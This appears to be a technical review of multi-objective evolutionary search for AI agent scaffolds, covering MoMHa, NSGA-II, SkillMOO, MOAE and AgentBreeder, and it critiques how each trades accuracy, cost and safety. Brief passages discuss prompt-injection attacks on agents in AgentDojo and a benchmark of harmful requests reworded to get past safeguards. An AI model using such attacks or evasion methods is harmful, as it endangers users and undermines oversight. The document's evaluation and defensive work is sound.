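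The token term does little more than break ties. With 50 examples marked right or wrong, one more correct answer raises accuracy by two points, which adds as much to R as saving 2,000 tokens per example. MoMHa's final scaffolds used 572 tokens per example on average, so cutting their use to zero would have raised R by less than 0.6 points.

It is uncertain whether the search used this rate. In the appendix, Mukherjee and Tanjim also give a formula from a joint search script. It subtracts ten points per 1,000 tokens and omits safety. Under that formula, token use could have meaningfully influenced selection.

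### Joint search against staged search

Mukherjee and Tanjim's central claim is that a search should pursue all the objectives at once. They compared MoMHa, which does this, with a staged version that first looked for accurate scaffolds, then for versions that used at least 20% fewer tokens and lost no more than two points of accuracy. Elsewhere, they describe the staged version as leaving safety until last. Averaged over the ten areas and 12 models, MoMHa scored 0.611 overall and the staged version 0.584. MoMHa's scaffolds also used 95 fewer tokens per example.

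They explain the gap by the order of decisions. The first stage settles on a costly design, and the second can only trim it, while a joint search can look for cheap designs from the beginning. This is plausible, but their results by area give a much smaller gap. The table compares the overall scores in their summary with averages of the results by area:

| Version | Overall, in the summary | Overall, from results by area | Safety, from results by area |
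|---|---|---|---|
| Joint search (MoMHa) | 0.611 | 0.617 | 0.783 |
| Staged search | 0.584 | 0.609 | 0.741 |
| No token term | 0.583 | 0.606 | 0.752 |
| No safety instructions | 0.584 | 0.606 | 0.717 |
| Feedback as one score, without logs | 0.604 | 0.606 | 0.760 |

The joint search leads the staged search by 2.7 points in the summary but by 0.7 in the results by area. Most of the difference comes from the staged search's capability score, which is 0.520 in the summary and 0.553 by area. The joint search's capability score by area is slightly lower, at 0.546, so its overall lead there comes entirely from safety. It leads the other four versions on safety by two to seven points. That lead may be real, but changing the judge alone moved the safety scores by up to five points.

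Mukherjee and Tanjim also ran the finished scaffolds on seven public benchmarks. Over all 17 sets of tasks, scaffolds from the joint search averaged 64.1% and those from the staged search averaged 62.6%. The whole difference comes from one mathematics benchmark, where the joint search's scaffold scored 78.5% and the staged search's scored 52.7%. Both averaged 63.2% on the other 16 sets.

The two examples Mukherjee and Tanjim give to support their explanation are also mixed. In fact checking, the joint search found a scaffold that used fewer tokens per example than the staged search's (536 against 1,483) but was less accurate (45.7% against 49.5%). At the stated rate, saving 947 tokens is worth about 0.9 points, less than the 3.8 points of accuracy lost, so the staged scaffold would score higher on R. In writing database queries, the joint search's scaffold was more accurate (36.8% against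 28.0%) but used slightly more tokens. The two searches arrived at different designs, but neither example shows that considering token use produced a better one.

### What the ablations can explain

Mukherjee and Tanjim ran an ablation, removing the token term to find out what it contributed. The overall score fell from 0.611 to 0.583, and token use rose from 572 to 641 per example. They conclude that pressure to save tokens leads to simpler scaffolds, which are also more accurate.

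That would be a useful finding, but it is an odd one, because the search without the token term selects directly for accuracy plus safety. On the examples used for selection, a thorough search of this kind should do at least as well on that total as a search that also scores token use. A simpler scaffold could still do better on new examples. But the search without the token term was also much smaller, using 1.35 million tokens to test candidates compared with 9.20 million for the full version, so it may have found weaker candidates. Capability also barely differs in the results by area (0.544 against 0.546), so there is little loss to explain.

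The stated explanation fails most clearly for the drop in entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. MoMHa's accuracy on this task was 56.2%, against 68.6% for the accuracy-only search. Mukherjee and Tanjim blame the token penalty, which they think pushed the search away from a thorough design that looked for each type of name separately.

They estimate that dropping that design saves 800 to 1,600 tokens per example. At the stated rate, this saving is worth 0.8 to 1.6 points, far too little to justify losing 12.4 points. At the rate in the other script, it would be worth 8 to 16 points, which could be enough. But MoMHa's scaffold used more tokens than the accuracy-only one (633 against 408), so it saved nothing by comparison.

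Results from the other versions are mixed. Accuracy in entity recognition was 69.1% without the token term, which fits the explanation, but the version without safety instructions kept the token term and still reached 66.5%. The comparison itself is also in doubt because every scaffold that the accuracy-only search wrote for entity recognition was invalid Python. Such a scaffold could hardly have scored 68.6%, so the figure may come from a hand-written scaffold that the system fell back on. Chance differences between searches explain the pattern at least as well as the token penalty does.

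None of the ablations removes safety from the reward. The version without safety instructions lacks a file of rules for Claude Code to read, but it still uses the same selection formula. The evidence for including safety in the reward therefore comes mainly from the accuracy-only search, which scored 0.569 on safety, compared with MoMHa's 0.781.

The 21-point gap is good evidence that searching for safe behaviour works better than not searching, but it is very little evidence on whether safety belongs in a weighted sum. Mukherjee and Tanjim attribute the whole gain to the additional objectives, but in the three safety areas their "accuracy-only search" was a hand-written scaffold that no search had improved. "Accuracy" in those areas already means refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, so a search on accuracy alone would also have selected for safe behaviour.

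### What the composite score hides

Mukherjee and Tanjim's final comparison, with its logarithmic token penalty, uses this score:

J = accuracy × safety / ln(tokens)

The appendix version of this formula multiplies the result by 6, and the published scores match only if that factor is included. On text classification, MoMHa had an accuracy of 0.730, a safety score of 0.781 and an average of 247 tokens. The main formula gives about 0.10 for these values, while the published score is 0.622. The factor doesn't change the rankings, but anyone who recalculates J from the main formula will get scores one-sixth of the published ones.

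A more serious issue is that the formula gives each method a single safety score, the average of its results in the three safety areas. The formula multiplies the method's score in every area by this average, even in areas with no harmful requests. MoMHa's safety score is 37% higher than the accuracy-only system's, so it gets 37% more credit for the same accuracy in every area.

On multiple-choice questions, MoMHa was 12 points less accurate than the accuracy-only system and used more than twice as many tokens, yet its J was slightly higher (0.408 against 0.407). It also had the best J of all the methods in entity recognition, where it lost 12.4 points of accuracy. A reader who saw only J would take both results as successes. A single score can be a reasonable basis for choosing one method for all purposes, but it doesn't reliably show where that method works well.

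Mukherjee and Tanjim checked whether MoMHa's lead depends on this formula by ranking 14 methods under eight formulas. These included four weighted sums, a product that ignores tokens, and a count based on Pareto dominance. MoMHa came first under all eight on the ten areas used in the search. On the public benchmarks, it came first under three formulas, second under the four weighted sums, and third under the dominance count.

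This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the exact form of J. But all eight formulas rank scaffolds that the search had already found using the same reward. To learn how the reward affects which scaffolds evolve, the researchers would have to repeat the search with different weights.

### Other models and repeated searches

A scaffold that suits the model used in the search may not suit another. All of MoMHa's scaffolds came from searches with Claude Haiku 4.5, and Mukherjee and Tanjim then ran them unchanged on 12 models. MoMHa had the highest J on eight of them and the best average (0.434, against 0.384 for the next best, the prompt optimiser DSPy). Its score on GPT-4.1 was 0.578, as good as on Haiku 4.5. This is encouraging because the gains clearly extended beyond one company's models.

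MoMHa did worst on o4-mini, with a J of 0.165 against 0.324 for DSPy. Mukherjee and Tanjim blame the long chains of reasoning that o4-mini writes regardless of the scaffold's instructions. But J divides by the logarithm of the token count, so tokens alone could halve the score only if one method used the square of the other's count, such as a million tokens instead of a thousand. MoMHa's accuracy or safety must also have been lower on this model. A weighted sum fixes the exchange rate between accuracy and tokens before the search begins, even though a sensible rate for one model can make little sense for another.

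The largest gap in the evidence is that Mukherjee and Tanjim seem to have run only one search for each version in each area. Their error bars are small, often below one percentage point, but they cover differences between models and test examples, not between repeated searches. If a second run of the same search would have found a noticeably better or worse scaffold, the comparisons between versions may mostly reflect luck.

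Some of Mukherjee and Tanjim's other experiments suggest that this variation is large. They repeated three of the searches using other models instead of Claude to write the scaffolds. In the illegal-activity area, J was 0.530 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.953 with Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. They conclude that the method works with any model as the author, but the result could also mean that two searches of the same kind can end with very different scores. In another test, J rose from 0.712 to 0.855 when they removed most of Claude Code's written guidance for the physical-harm area.

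Settling the question would take many repeated searches. If the overall score varies between repeats with a standard deviation of three points, the researchers would need to run joint and staged search about 20 times each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.7 points between them.

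## Keeping every candidate that no other beats

A search can keep every candidate on the Pareto front and breed from all of them, without fixing weights in advance. Someone still has to choose between the candidates at the end, but they can first see how much of one measure they would give up to gain on another, and they can change their mind without running a new search. This approach also keeps candidates where the front curves inward, which a weighted sum can never select.

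The front rarely has exactly as many members as the search can keep, so the search needs a rule for filling spare places or dropping surplus members. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced NSGA-II, the best-known method for this.

### How NSGA-II chooses survivors

Suppose A, B, C and D, the four candidates from the first worked example, have produced four children, H, J, K and L. The search can keep only four of the eight.

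| Candidate | Task score | Safety | Dominated by | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | none | 1 | infinite |
| H | 0.79 | 0.50 | none | 1 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | none | 1 | 0.88 |
| J | 0.67 | 0.74 | none | 1 | 1.07 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | none | 1 | infinite |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | B, J | 2 | not needed |
| L | 0.45 | 0.80 | C | 2 | not needed |
| K | 0.55 | 0.55 | B, D, J | 3 | not needed |

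NSGA-II starts with non-dominated sorting. For each candidate, it counts how many others dominate it, and the candidates with a count of zero form the first front. It then sets these aside and lowers the counts of the candidates they dominate. Those that now reach zero form the second front, and the process repeats until every candidate has a front. K is in the third front because D, which is in the second, dominates it.

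NSGA-II fills the places for survivors from the first front, then the second, and so on. Here the first front has five members for four places, so NSGA-II drops the one with the smallest crowding distance, a measure of how far apart a candidate's neighbours are. B's neighbours are J and H. Their task scores differ by 0.12, or 0.40 of the front's range of 0.30, and their safety scores differ by 0.24, or 0.48 of the range of 0.50. B's crowding distance is the sum, 0.88. The candidates at either end of an objective get an infinite distance, which protects them from being dropped.

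B has the smallest distance, so the search drops it, even though it is the most balanced candidate. The search keeps A, which scores one point more than H on the task but ten points less on safety. Protecting the candidates at the ends preserves a wide choice, but it can also preserve useless ones. In a search on task score and cost, for example, an agent that gives up at once would be kept because it is the cheapest.

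To choose parents for the next generation, NSGA-II repeatedly draws two survivors at random and takes the one from the better front, or the less crowded one if both are in the same front. Because parents and children compete for the same places, a good candidate can't disappear just because its children are worse. But when scores are noisy, this also protects a candidate that scored well by luck.

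Deb and colleagues tested NSGA-II mainly on nine mathematical problems with two objectives, using populations of 100 and 25,000 evaluations per run. It produced a better spread of solutions than two rival methods on all nine problems and came closer to the true front on seven. The scores in these problems were exact and took almost no computation, whereas a search over agents has noisy scores and must work with far fewer of them.

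### Evolving skills for pass rate and cost

SkillMOO applies NSGA-II to the skills that a coding agent loads. Each candidate is a bundle of skills for one software task, and the first generation contains different subsets of the available skills. The coding agent attempts the task with each bundle, and NSGA-II selects bundles by pass rate and dollar cost. A second agent reads the results and failure logs and edits the surviving bundles, for instance by removing a skill or rewriting an outdated instruction.

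With a population of four and three generations, each search tests at most 16 bundles. Gong and colleagues ran it on 16 tasks, with these average results:

| Skills | Pass rate | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved bundle | 0.39 | $0.71 |
| Original bundle | 0.14 | $0.89 |
| None | 0.21 | $0.64 |

The evolved bundles and having no skills at all both dominate the original bundles on these averages, so the original bundles are an easy baseline. Compared with no skills, the evolved bundles raise the pass rate by 18 points and cost seven cents more per run. That is still a large gain, although four of the tasks contribute nothing to it because no method passed them.

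The gain may not carry over to new tasks, because Gong and colleagues evolved each bundle on the same task they used to evaluate it, and the editing agent could read why earlier attempts had failed. They leave transfer to unseen tasks for future work. The pass rates are also unclear. A run is supposed to count only if it passes every test, but one task has an average of 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.03, which ten pass-or-fail runs can't produce. Some of the scores probably give partial credit.

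The experiment also provides little evidence about NSGA-II itself, since it includes no search on pass rate alone or on a weighted sum. The recorded edits show how selection on two objectives works. Of 16 edits that removed skills, 13 raised the pass rate. None of the nine edits that added skills did, but all nine lowered the cost, which is enough for a place on a front. Gong and colleagues took these edits from the front and left out any that had no effect, so the counts don't measure how often such edits work in general.

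They also report that the search raised hypervolume, the size of the region a set of candidates dominates, by up to 5,031%. That figure comes from a task on which hypervolume rose from 0.0016 to 0.0798. On another task it rose from 0.0081 to 0.1783, an increase more than twice as large but only 2,110% in percentage terms, because the starting value was higher. Rounding the starting value also affects the percentage. Starting values of 0.00155 and 0.00165 both round to about 0.0016 but give gains of about 5,050% and 4,740%.

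In SkillMOO's calculation, a bundle that never passes covers no area, so its hypervolume should be zero, and a percentage gain over zero would be meaningless. On four tasks the original bundle had a pass rate of 0.00, but the reported baseline hypervolumes are slightly above zero and the gains range from 807% to 2,892%. The pass rates may be tiny fractions that round to zero, or the hypervolumes may come from different runs. Either way, the percentages are large mostly because the baselines are close to zero. Gong and colleagues warn about near-zero baselines, but still use these percentages to estimate that each 1% gain costs less than two cents.

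### A small search for every request

MOAE evolves an agent's instructions separately for each request. Its three objectives are task score, the risk score for following untrusted content, and trajectory quality. Trajectory quality measures whether, on the way to its answer, the agent made valid tool calls, looked up the information it needed, based its plan on that information, and avoided repeating itself.

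The agent first runs with its default instructions. In each of two generations, the search then picks three parents from the archive, one with the best task score, one with the best trajectory and one with the lowest risk. The trajectory and risk parents must also have a task score within 0.02 of the archive's best, which stops the search from building on an agent that is safe only because it achieves little.

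For each parent, the evaluator lists what went wrong on the chosen objective, and a language model edits the instructions to fix it. In one example, the parent had planned a trip without checking it against the traveller's $1,200 budget. The new instructions required the agent to add up all costs before finishing, and the next run met every constraint. After each generation, the archive drops any candidate that another one dominates. Each request takes seven runs, made up of one initial run and two generations of three children.

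Jiang and colleagues compared MOAE with the unmodified agent, with Best-of-7, which runs the default instructions seven times and chooses one result, and with a search that gives each objective a weight of one third. These are the results on 180 TravelPlanner requests:

| Model | Method | Task score | Trajectory | Risk | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Unmodified | 0.493 | 0.946 | 0.533 | 59,400 |
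| Qwen3 | Best-of-7 | 0.557 | 0.969 | 0.369 | 477,000 |
| Qwen3 | Equal weights | 0.546 | 0.964 | 0.391 | 458,800 |
| Qwen3 | MOAE | 0.585 | 0.972 | 0.400 | 450,700 |
| Gemma | Unmodified | 0.748 | 0.962 | 0.304 | 56,600 |
| Gemma | Best-of-7 | 0.816 | 0.967 | 0.280 | 392,200 |
| Gemma | Equal weights | 0.792 | 0.972 | 0.207 | 398,700 |
| Gemma | MOAE | 0.844 | 0.974 | 0.208 | 396,600 |
| DeepSeek | Unmodified | 0.631 | 0.889 | 0.275 | 60,400 |
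| DeepSeek | Best-of-7 | 0.705 | 0.919 | 0.244 | 438,400 |
| DeepSeek | Equal weights | 0.643 | 0.926 | 0.280 | 422,900 |
| DeepSeek | MOAE | 0.726 | 0.935 | 0.179 | 396,300 |

MOAE has the best task score and trajectory of the four on every model. It has the lowest risk only on DeepSeek. On Qwen3, Best-of-7 is slightly safer.

The improvement over the unmodified agent is much less informative than it looks, because the evaluator that grades the final answer also chose it from seven attempts, and MOAE's final rule rejects any attempt that did worse than the first on task score or risk. Even repeating the default instructions then produces a higher score. Best-of-7 alone achieves between 70% and 78% of MOAE's gain in task score with about the same number of tokens. All the methods that make seven attempts use roughly seven times as many tokens as the unmodified agent. For 79 of the 180 requests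 on Gemma, MOAE returned the answer from the first run, so the other six runs did not change the answer.

Best-of-7, which only repeats runs, also beats the equal-weight search on task score for all three models, so the equal-weight search is a weak baseline. Part of its weakness may come from how the comparison was set up. The equal-weight search can return only candidates that improved on their parents' weighted sum, while MOAE and Best-of-7 choose from all seven runs. Choosing from all seven runs of the equal-weight search as well would have shown how much this difference matters.

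Jiang and colleagues also ran an adaptation of MOCHA's selection method, which uses Chebyshev distance. It ended with lower risk than MOAE on Gemma (0.193) and Qwen3 (0.347), but also with lower task scores, so neither method dominates the other on these two models.

On 200 requests from TravelPlanner's test set, MOAE scored 0.861 on the task and Best-of-7 scored 0.852, a smaller gap than in the main experiment. In three runs on another subset of the test set, the gap was much larger (0.879 against 0.778). In those runs, the confidence intervals for MOAE's lead over the Chebyshev method on task score and risk generally included zero. MOAE clearly led only in trajectory quality. The reported lead is 0.034, but the averages given for the two methods, 0.991 and 0.988, differ by only 0.003.

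### What the archive contributes

The central idea of MOAE is to keep every undominated candidate as a possible parent. To test it, Jiang and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and measured the improvement over the unmodified agent on Gemma:

| Version | Gain in task score | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full MOAE | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Without the archive | 0.087 | 0.079 |
| Without the evaluator's diagnoses | 0.047 | 0.079 |
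| Without directed edits | 0.044 | 0.055 |

Removing the archive reduces the gain in task score by less than a tenth, while removing the diagnoses reduces it by about half. Most of the benefit seems to come from giving the editing model diagnoses of what went wrong. The archive's small effect isn't very surprising in a search this short. When the first generation begins, the archive contains only the initial run, so all three children have the same parent. The archive can influence only the three runs of the second generation, when it holds two candidates on average.

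The archive looks better on other measurements. Full MOAE had a normalised hypervolume gain of 0.52, compared with 0.43 without the archive and 0.41 for the equal-weight search. At least one child improved on the first run in all three objectives for 13.9% of the 180 requests, compared with 8.9% without the archive, a difference of nine requests. Several of the confidence intervals overlap, and Jiang and colleagues describe the advantage as potential, not established for every comparison. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially when every method handles the same requests, but they leave the size of any benefit uncertain.

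A longer search would be a better test, because an archive helps more when a candidate that looks unpromising now can become a useful parent many generations later.

### What the ends of the front cost

Keeping the front has a more certain benefit, which is that it shows what people would have to give up. For each request, the same seven runs can supply the candidate with the best task score, the one with the lowest risk, or a compromise. These are the averages on Gemma:

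| Choice | Task score | Trajectory | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 0.748 | 0.962 | 0.304 |
| Best task score | 0.871 | 0.983 | 0.247 |
| Lowest risk | 0.650 | 0.913 | 0.063 |
| Compromise | 0.844 | 0.974 | 0.208 |

Always taking the safest candidate cuts risk by about four-fifths compared with the unmodified agent, but it lowers the task score by ten points and leaves it 22 points below that of the candidate that is best at the task. The loss in task score depends on the model. On Qwen3, the safest candidates had an average risk of 0.129, down from 0.533, and their task score of 0.497 was no worse than the unmodified agent's.

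A designer using weighted sums would have to run several searches to get such a range. Jiang and colleagues tried three more sets of weights on Gemma. Putting half the weight on safety gave a risk of 0.142 and a task score of 0.742, and putting half on the task gave 0.236 and 0.814. Neither result was as extreme as the ends of MOAE's front. Some of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the results, because the final selection rule for the weighted searches favoured balanced candidates, whereas the ends of MOAE's front are the most extreme candidates on one objective.

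The experiments on AgentDojo, where attackers try to take over an agent, show another cost. Their results are in percent:

| Setting | Method | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Tool Knowledge attack | Unmodified | 32.8 | 0 |
| | Best-of-7 | 32.8 | 0 |
| | MOAE | 40.6 | 0 |
| Gemma, direct injection | Unmodified | 38.7 | 4.8 |
| | Best-of-7 | 39.1 | 1.6 |
| | MOAE | 41.9 | 0 |
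| Qwen3, official attacks | Unmodified | 45.3 | 9.4 |
| | Best-of-7 | 51.6 | 7.8 |
| | MOAE | 57.8 | 0 |

On Qwen3, MOAE completed more tasks and reduced successful attacks from six in 64 to none. Best-of-7 had five successful attacks, and a fall from five to none would happen by chance about one time in 16. Having no successful attacks in only 64 cases also proves little. There was no equal-weight search on AgentDojo, so these results can't show whether keeping a front is safer than using a weighted sum.

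The zeros also cover only the run that MOAE finally chose, so an attack that succeeded in one of the other six runs doesn't count. This is harmless in a benchmark, where the agent's actions aren't real, but in actual use the agent might already have sent the email or made the payment. Jiang and colleagues say that the method may be unsuitable where actions are irreversible. A search that develops reusable instructions in a sandbox avoids this problem because the risky runs happen there, before anyone uses the agent.

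### Why dominance selects weakly with many objectives

Selection by dominance weakens with as few as three objectives, because a candidate that would otherwise dominate another may score worse on any objective that is added. According to *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021), the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other is 1/2^(m−1) for m objectives, if the objectives are independent and there are no ties. That is 50% with two objectives, 25% with three and about 6% with five.

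The same effect makes fronts larger. Suppose a search has produced 100 candidates with random scores on two independent objectives. Rank them from best to worst on the first objective. The candidate in place k is undominated only if it has the best score on the second objective among the first k candidates, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected size of the front is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

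*On expected number of maximal points in polytopes* gives this sum for two objectives. With three, the candidate ranked kth on one objective is kept if none of the first k beats it on both of the others. This has probability (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/k, and these probabilities add up to about 14 candidates. Repeating the step gives 28 candidates with four objectives and 44 with five.

Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that among n random candidates, dominated candidates nearly disappear once the number of objectives exceeds about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of n. For 100 candidates, this threshold is about 13 objectives, where an average of about one candidate is dominated.

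Adding an objective therefore makes selection less strict, even when the objective is worth measuring. If a search on two objectives added a third score that was pure noise, its front of random candidates would grow from about 5 to 14, and most of the new members would be there by luck. A noisy safety test can enlarge the front in much the same way.

Real objectives are rarely independent. Allmendinger and colleagues note that one candidate dominates another more often when objectives tend to rise together and less often when they conflict. Seven random candidates with three independent objectives would have a front of about 4.1 on average, while MOAE's final archive held 2.5. MOAE's objectives probably rise together, since an agent that looks up the right information is also more likely to plan a valid trip. Conflicting objectives, such as thoroughness and low cost, would make the front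 larger.

The problem also appears sooner in small populations. In SkillMOO, four parents and four children compete for four places. Among eight random candidates, an average of 2.7 are on the front with two objectives and 4.5 with three, which is more than the places available. If safety were added to SkillMOO's two objectives, crowding distance could decide many of the survivors, and it favors candidates that differ from the others regardless of how good they are.

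Crowding distance also has problems with more than two objectives. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) studies a simple benchmark in which every solution is on the front and the algorithm only has to find them all. NSGA-II does this efficiently with two objectives, but with three or more it can't do so in any reasonable time, even with a population several times the size of the front.

The reason is that crowding distance is calculated separately for each objective. On a front with two objectives, moving up on one means moving down on the other, so a candidate has the same neighbours on both. With three, two candidates can be next to each other on cost but far apart on the other objectives, which makes the crowding distance misleading. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) shows that a corrected distance fixes the problem on the standard benchmarks.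 These proofs assume exact scores and populations large enough to cover the front, so they are more useful for understanding the flaw in the formula than for predicting how a search over a dozen agents will behave.

### Decomposition, reference points and hypervolume

The main remedies add another way to compare candidates when neither dominates the other. Each requires making some of the choices that keeping the whole front was meant to postpone.

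Decomposition turns one search with several objectives into many searches, each with a single score. *MOEA/D* (Zhang and Li, 2007) starts with evenly spread sets of weights, for example 90% on task score and 10% on safety, then 80% and 20%, and so on. Each set defines its own score, such as a weighted Chebyshev distance to be minimised, and the search keeps the best candidate for each set. It creates a new candidate by combining two that were kept for similar weights. The new candidate then replaces the current best for any neighbouring set of weights where it scores better. Each score gives a clear ranking, so selection doesn't weaken as objectives are added.

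The method assumes that the objectives have comparable scales and that evenly spread weights lead to usefully spread candidates. It also assumes that neighbouring contests have similar solutions, because it combines them. This is plausible when a design consists of numbers that can change gradually, but scaffolds are less predictable. A small increase in the weight on safety might favour a very different design, such as one with a second model that checks every action, and combining that design with its neighbour could produce something worse than either.

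NSGA-III, introduced in *An Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm* (Deb and Jain, 2014), keeps non-dominated sorting but replaces crowding distance with reference points. It puts all objectives on a common scale and spreads the points evenly over a plane that represents the possible trade-offs. It then draws a line from the ideal point through each reference point and assigns each candidate to the nearest line. If the last front has more candidates than there are places left, the search fills those places from the lines with the fewest survivors.

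This guarantees variety only if the front extends in all those directions, since some lines may never meet a good candidate. The scaling also depends on the most extreme candidates found so far, so a few unusual measurements can shift every comparison. Deb and Jain tested the method on problems with three to 15 objectives and got satisfactory results on all of them, though one version of MOEA/D did better on some.

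The larger obstacle for agents is the number of points. With M objectives and p divisions along each, the method needs

(M + p − 1)! / (p! × (M − 1)!)

points, and a population of about the same size. Deb and Jain used 12 divisions for three objectives, which gives 91 points and a population of 92. Testing one candidate in the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $350, so a single generation of 92 such agents would cost around $32,000. Keeping 12 divisions with five objectives would take 1,820 points. A designer who already knows which trade-offs are acceptable can place a few points there instead, but that means stating preferences before the search.

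Hypervolume offers a third tie-breaker. As *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) explains, the algorithm SMS-EMOA also sorts candidates into fronts first, but it uses hypervolume to choose within the last one. It drops the candidate whose removal would lose the least. With the reference point at (0, 0), the candidates in the earlier table contribute as follows:

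- A adds 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0040.
- H adds 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.0090.
- B adds 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.0060.
- J adds 0.17 × 0.04 = 0.0068.
- C adds 0.50 × 0.16 = 0.0800.

SMS-EMOA would drop A and keep B, the reverse of what NSGA-II did with the same eight candidates. SMS-EMOA's choice seems better here, because A scores only one point higher than H on the task and far lower on safety.

Computing hypervolume becomes very slow as objectives are added, which Deb and Jain list among the main difficulties of problems with many objectives. This matters little for agents, because running a few candidates takes far longer than computing the volume they cover. Changing an objective's unit, for example from dollars to cents, doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every contribution by the same factor.

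The position of the reference point affects which candidate the search drops. If the designer moved the point from 0 to −0.5 on safety, A's contribution would rise to 0.0090 while B's stayed at 0.0060, and the search would then drop B. A distant reference point favours candidates at the ends of the front, much as crowding distance does, and a closer one favours those in the middle.

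## Selecting within groups of similar designs: the AgentBreeder experiments

NSGA-II compares every candidate with every other, so a new kind of design must compete with refined versions of older designs as soon as it appears. Quality-diversity search gives new designs more time to improve by letting candidates compete only with similar ones. Rosser and Foerster combined this idea with Pareto fronts to evolve scaffolds for both capability and safety, and reported an average safety gain of 79.4%.

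### Competition among similar designs

In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) describe a simple form of quality-diversity search called MAP-Elites. The designer chooses a performance measure and a few features on which designs should vary, then divides the range of each feature into intervals to form a grid. In a search for fast robots that vary in height and weight, one cell is for tall, heavy robots and another for short, light ones.

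Each cell keeps only the fastest robot found so far for its height and weight. At each step, the search picks an occupied cell at random, copies its robot with a random change, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. The copy goes into the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot.

The search doesn't try to raise or lower height or weight, so they are not objectives. A search over agents could treat running cost the same way, keeping the best agent at each cost level. Nobody would then have to decide in advance how much task score a dollar is worth.

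Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. In 20 runs, it found more varied networks than an evolutionary algorithm that selected on performance alone, and its best network was usually better too. The ancestors of good networks had often come from distant parts of the grid, so a design that was the best only among similar designs could lead to a better one elsewhere. Mouret and Clune call their data preliminary, and they think the problem favours diversity because small improvements often lead to dead ends.

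*Multi-Objective Quality Diversity Optimization* (Pierrot, Richard and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to several objectives by keeping a Pareto front in each cell. On three simulated robots that had to run fast with little effort, the extended method found good trade-offs for a much wider range of gaits than NSGA-II did. Its best trade-offs overall were about as good as NSGA-II's on the robots and slightly worse on two mathematical problems. Each run used a million evaluations, far more than is practical in a search over agents.

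### How AgentBreeder works

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) evolves scaffolds in which several copies of a language model, always GPT-4o mini, work together. In one evolved scaffold, agents acting as experts in physics, biology and chemistry analyse a question, a devil's advocate challenges each of them, and two further agents merge the answers and check the format.

The search starts from seven hand-designed seed scaffolds, taken from an earlier search called ADAS. One has the model reason step by step, for example, and another has several copies debate. Each generation then goes through the following steps:

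1. The search tests the new scaffolds on one capability benchmark and one safety benchmark.
2. An embedding model turns each scaffold's name and code into 12 numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts all the scaffolds found so far into groups, using those numbers.
4. The search finds the Pareto front of capability and safety within each group. The scaffolds on these fronts are the possible parents.
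5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten new scaffolds, each by changing one parent or combining two.

The search never deletes a scaffold, so a run of 20 generations ends with 207, including the seeds.

Grouping keeps designs that a single front would exclude. In the first worked example, B dominated D. If D were in a group with only C, D would still be a possible parent, because C is safer but worse at the task. Grouping also weakens selection, because more candidates become possible parents. Among 200 random candidates with two independent objectives, the overall front has about six members on average. If the same candidates form ten groups of 20, each group's front has about 3.6 members on average, for a total of about 36 possible parents.

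The groups also depend on the scaffolds' text rather than their behaviour, so two scaffolds that work in the same way can end up in different groups because one has a different name or longer prompts. A MAP-Elites grid is easier to interpret because the designer chooses its features, but the designer has to know which features matter. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) also avoids a fixed grid, and points out that this makes a Pareto front harder to define because a candidate no longer has a definite cell.

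Rosser and Foerster ran the search once for each of three capability benchmarks. DROP tests reading comprehension that involves counting, adding or sorting. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science. The safety benchmark, SaladData, consists of harmful requests reworded to get past a model's safeguards. A language model judged whether each response was safe, using yes-or-no questions based on Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. During the search each scaffold responded to 100 of these requests, so a safety score near 50% had a margin of error of about ten points either way.

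To choose the capability questions for the search, Rosser and Foerster first ran the step-by-step seed on 1,000 questions, then tested new scaffolds on equal numbers that it had got right and wrong. The resulting samples were harder than the full benchmarks for DROP and MMLU, where the seed scores about 67% and 80%, but easier for GPQA, where it scores only 31%. Balancing the questions makes improvements easier to see, but it can also change which scaffold looks best. Suppose a new scaffold scores ten points higher than the seed on the MMLU questions the seed got wrong and five points lower on the ones it got right. It would gain 2.5 points on the balanced sample but lose two on the full benchmark.

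### Rebuilding the 79.4% gain

For each run, Rosser and Foerster report the most capable scaffold, the safest one, and the one they consider best on capability, safety and helpfulness together. They measured helpfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. The search did not use the helpfulness scores to select scaffolds.

These are the results in percent, with 95% confidence intervals from 250 held-out test items. The seed rows give the best score that any seed reached on each measure, so they combine scores from different seeds.

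| Run | Scaffold | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Best seed scores | 78.0 ± 3.9 | 40.8 ± 5.6 | 87.2 ± 4.0 |
| | Most capable | 79.0 ± 3.8 | 46.4 ± 6.4 | 88.0 ± 4.0 |
| | Safest, also best overall | 62.0 ± 4.8 | 86.0 ± 4.0 | 83.6 ± 4.4 |
| MMLU | Best seed scores | 81.6 ± 4.8 | 40.8 ± 5.6 | 87.2 ± 4.0 |
| | Most capable | 85.2 ± 4.4 | 54.0 ± 5.6 | 81.2 ± 4.4 |
| | Safest, also best overall | 84.0 ± 4.4 | 84.4 ± 4.0 | 76.0 ± 5.2 |
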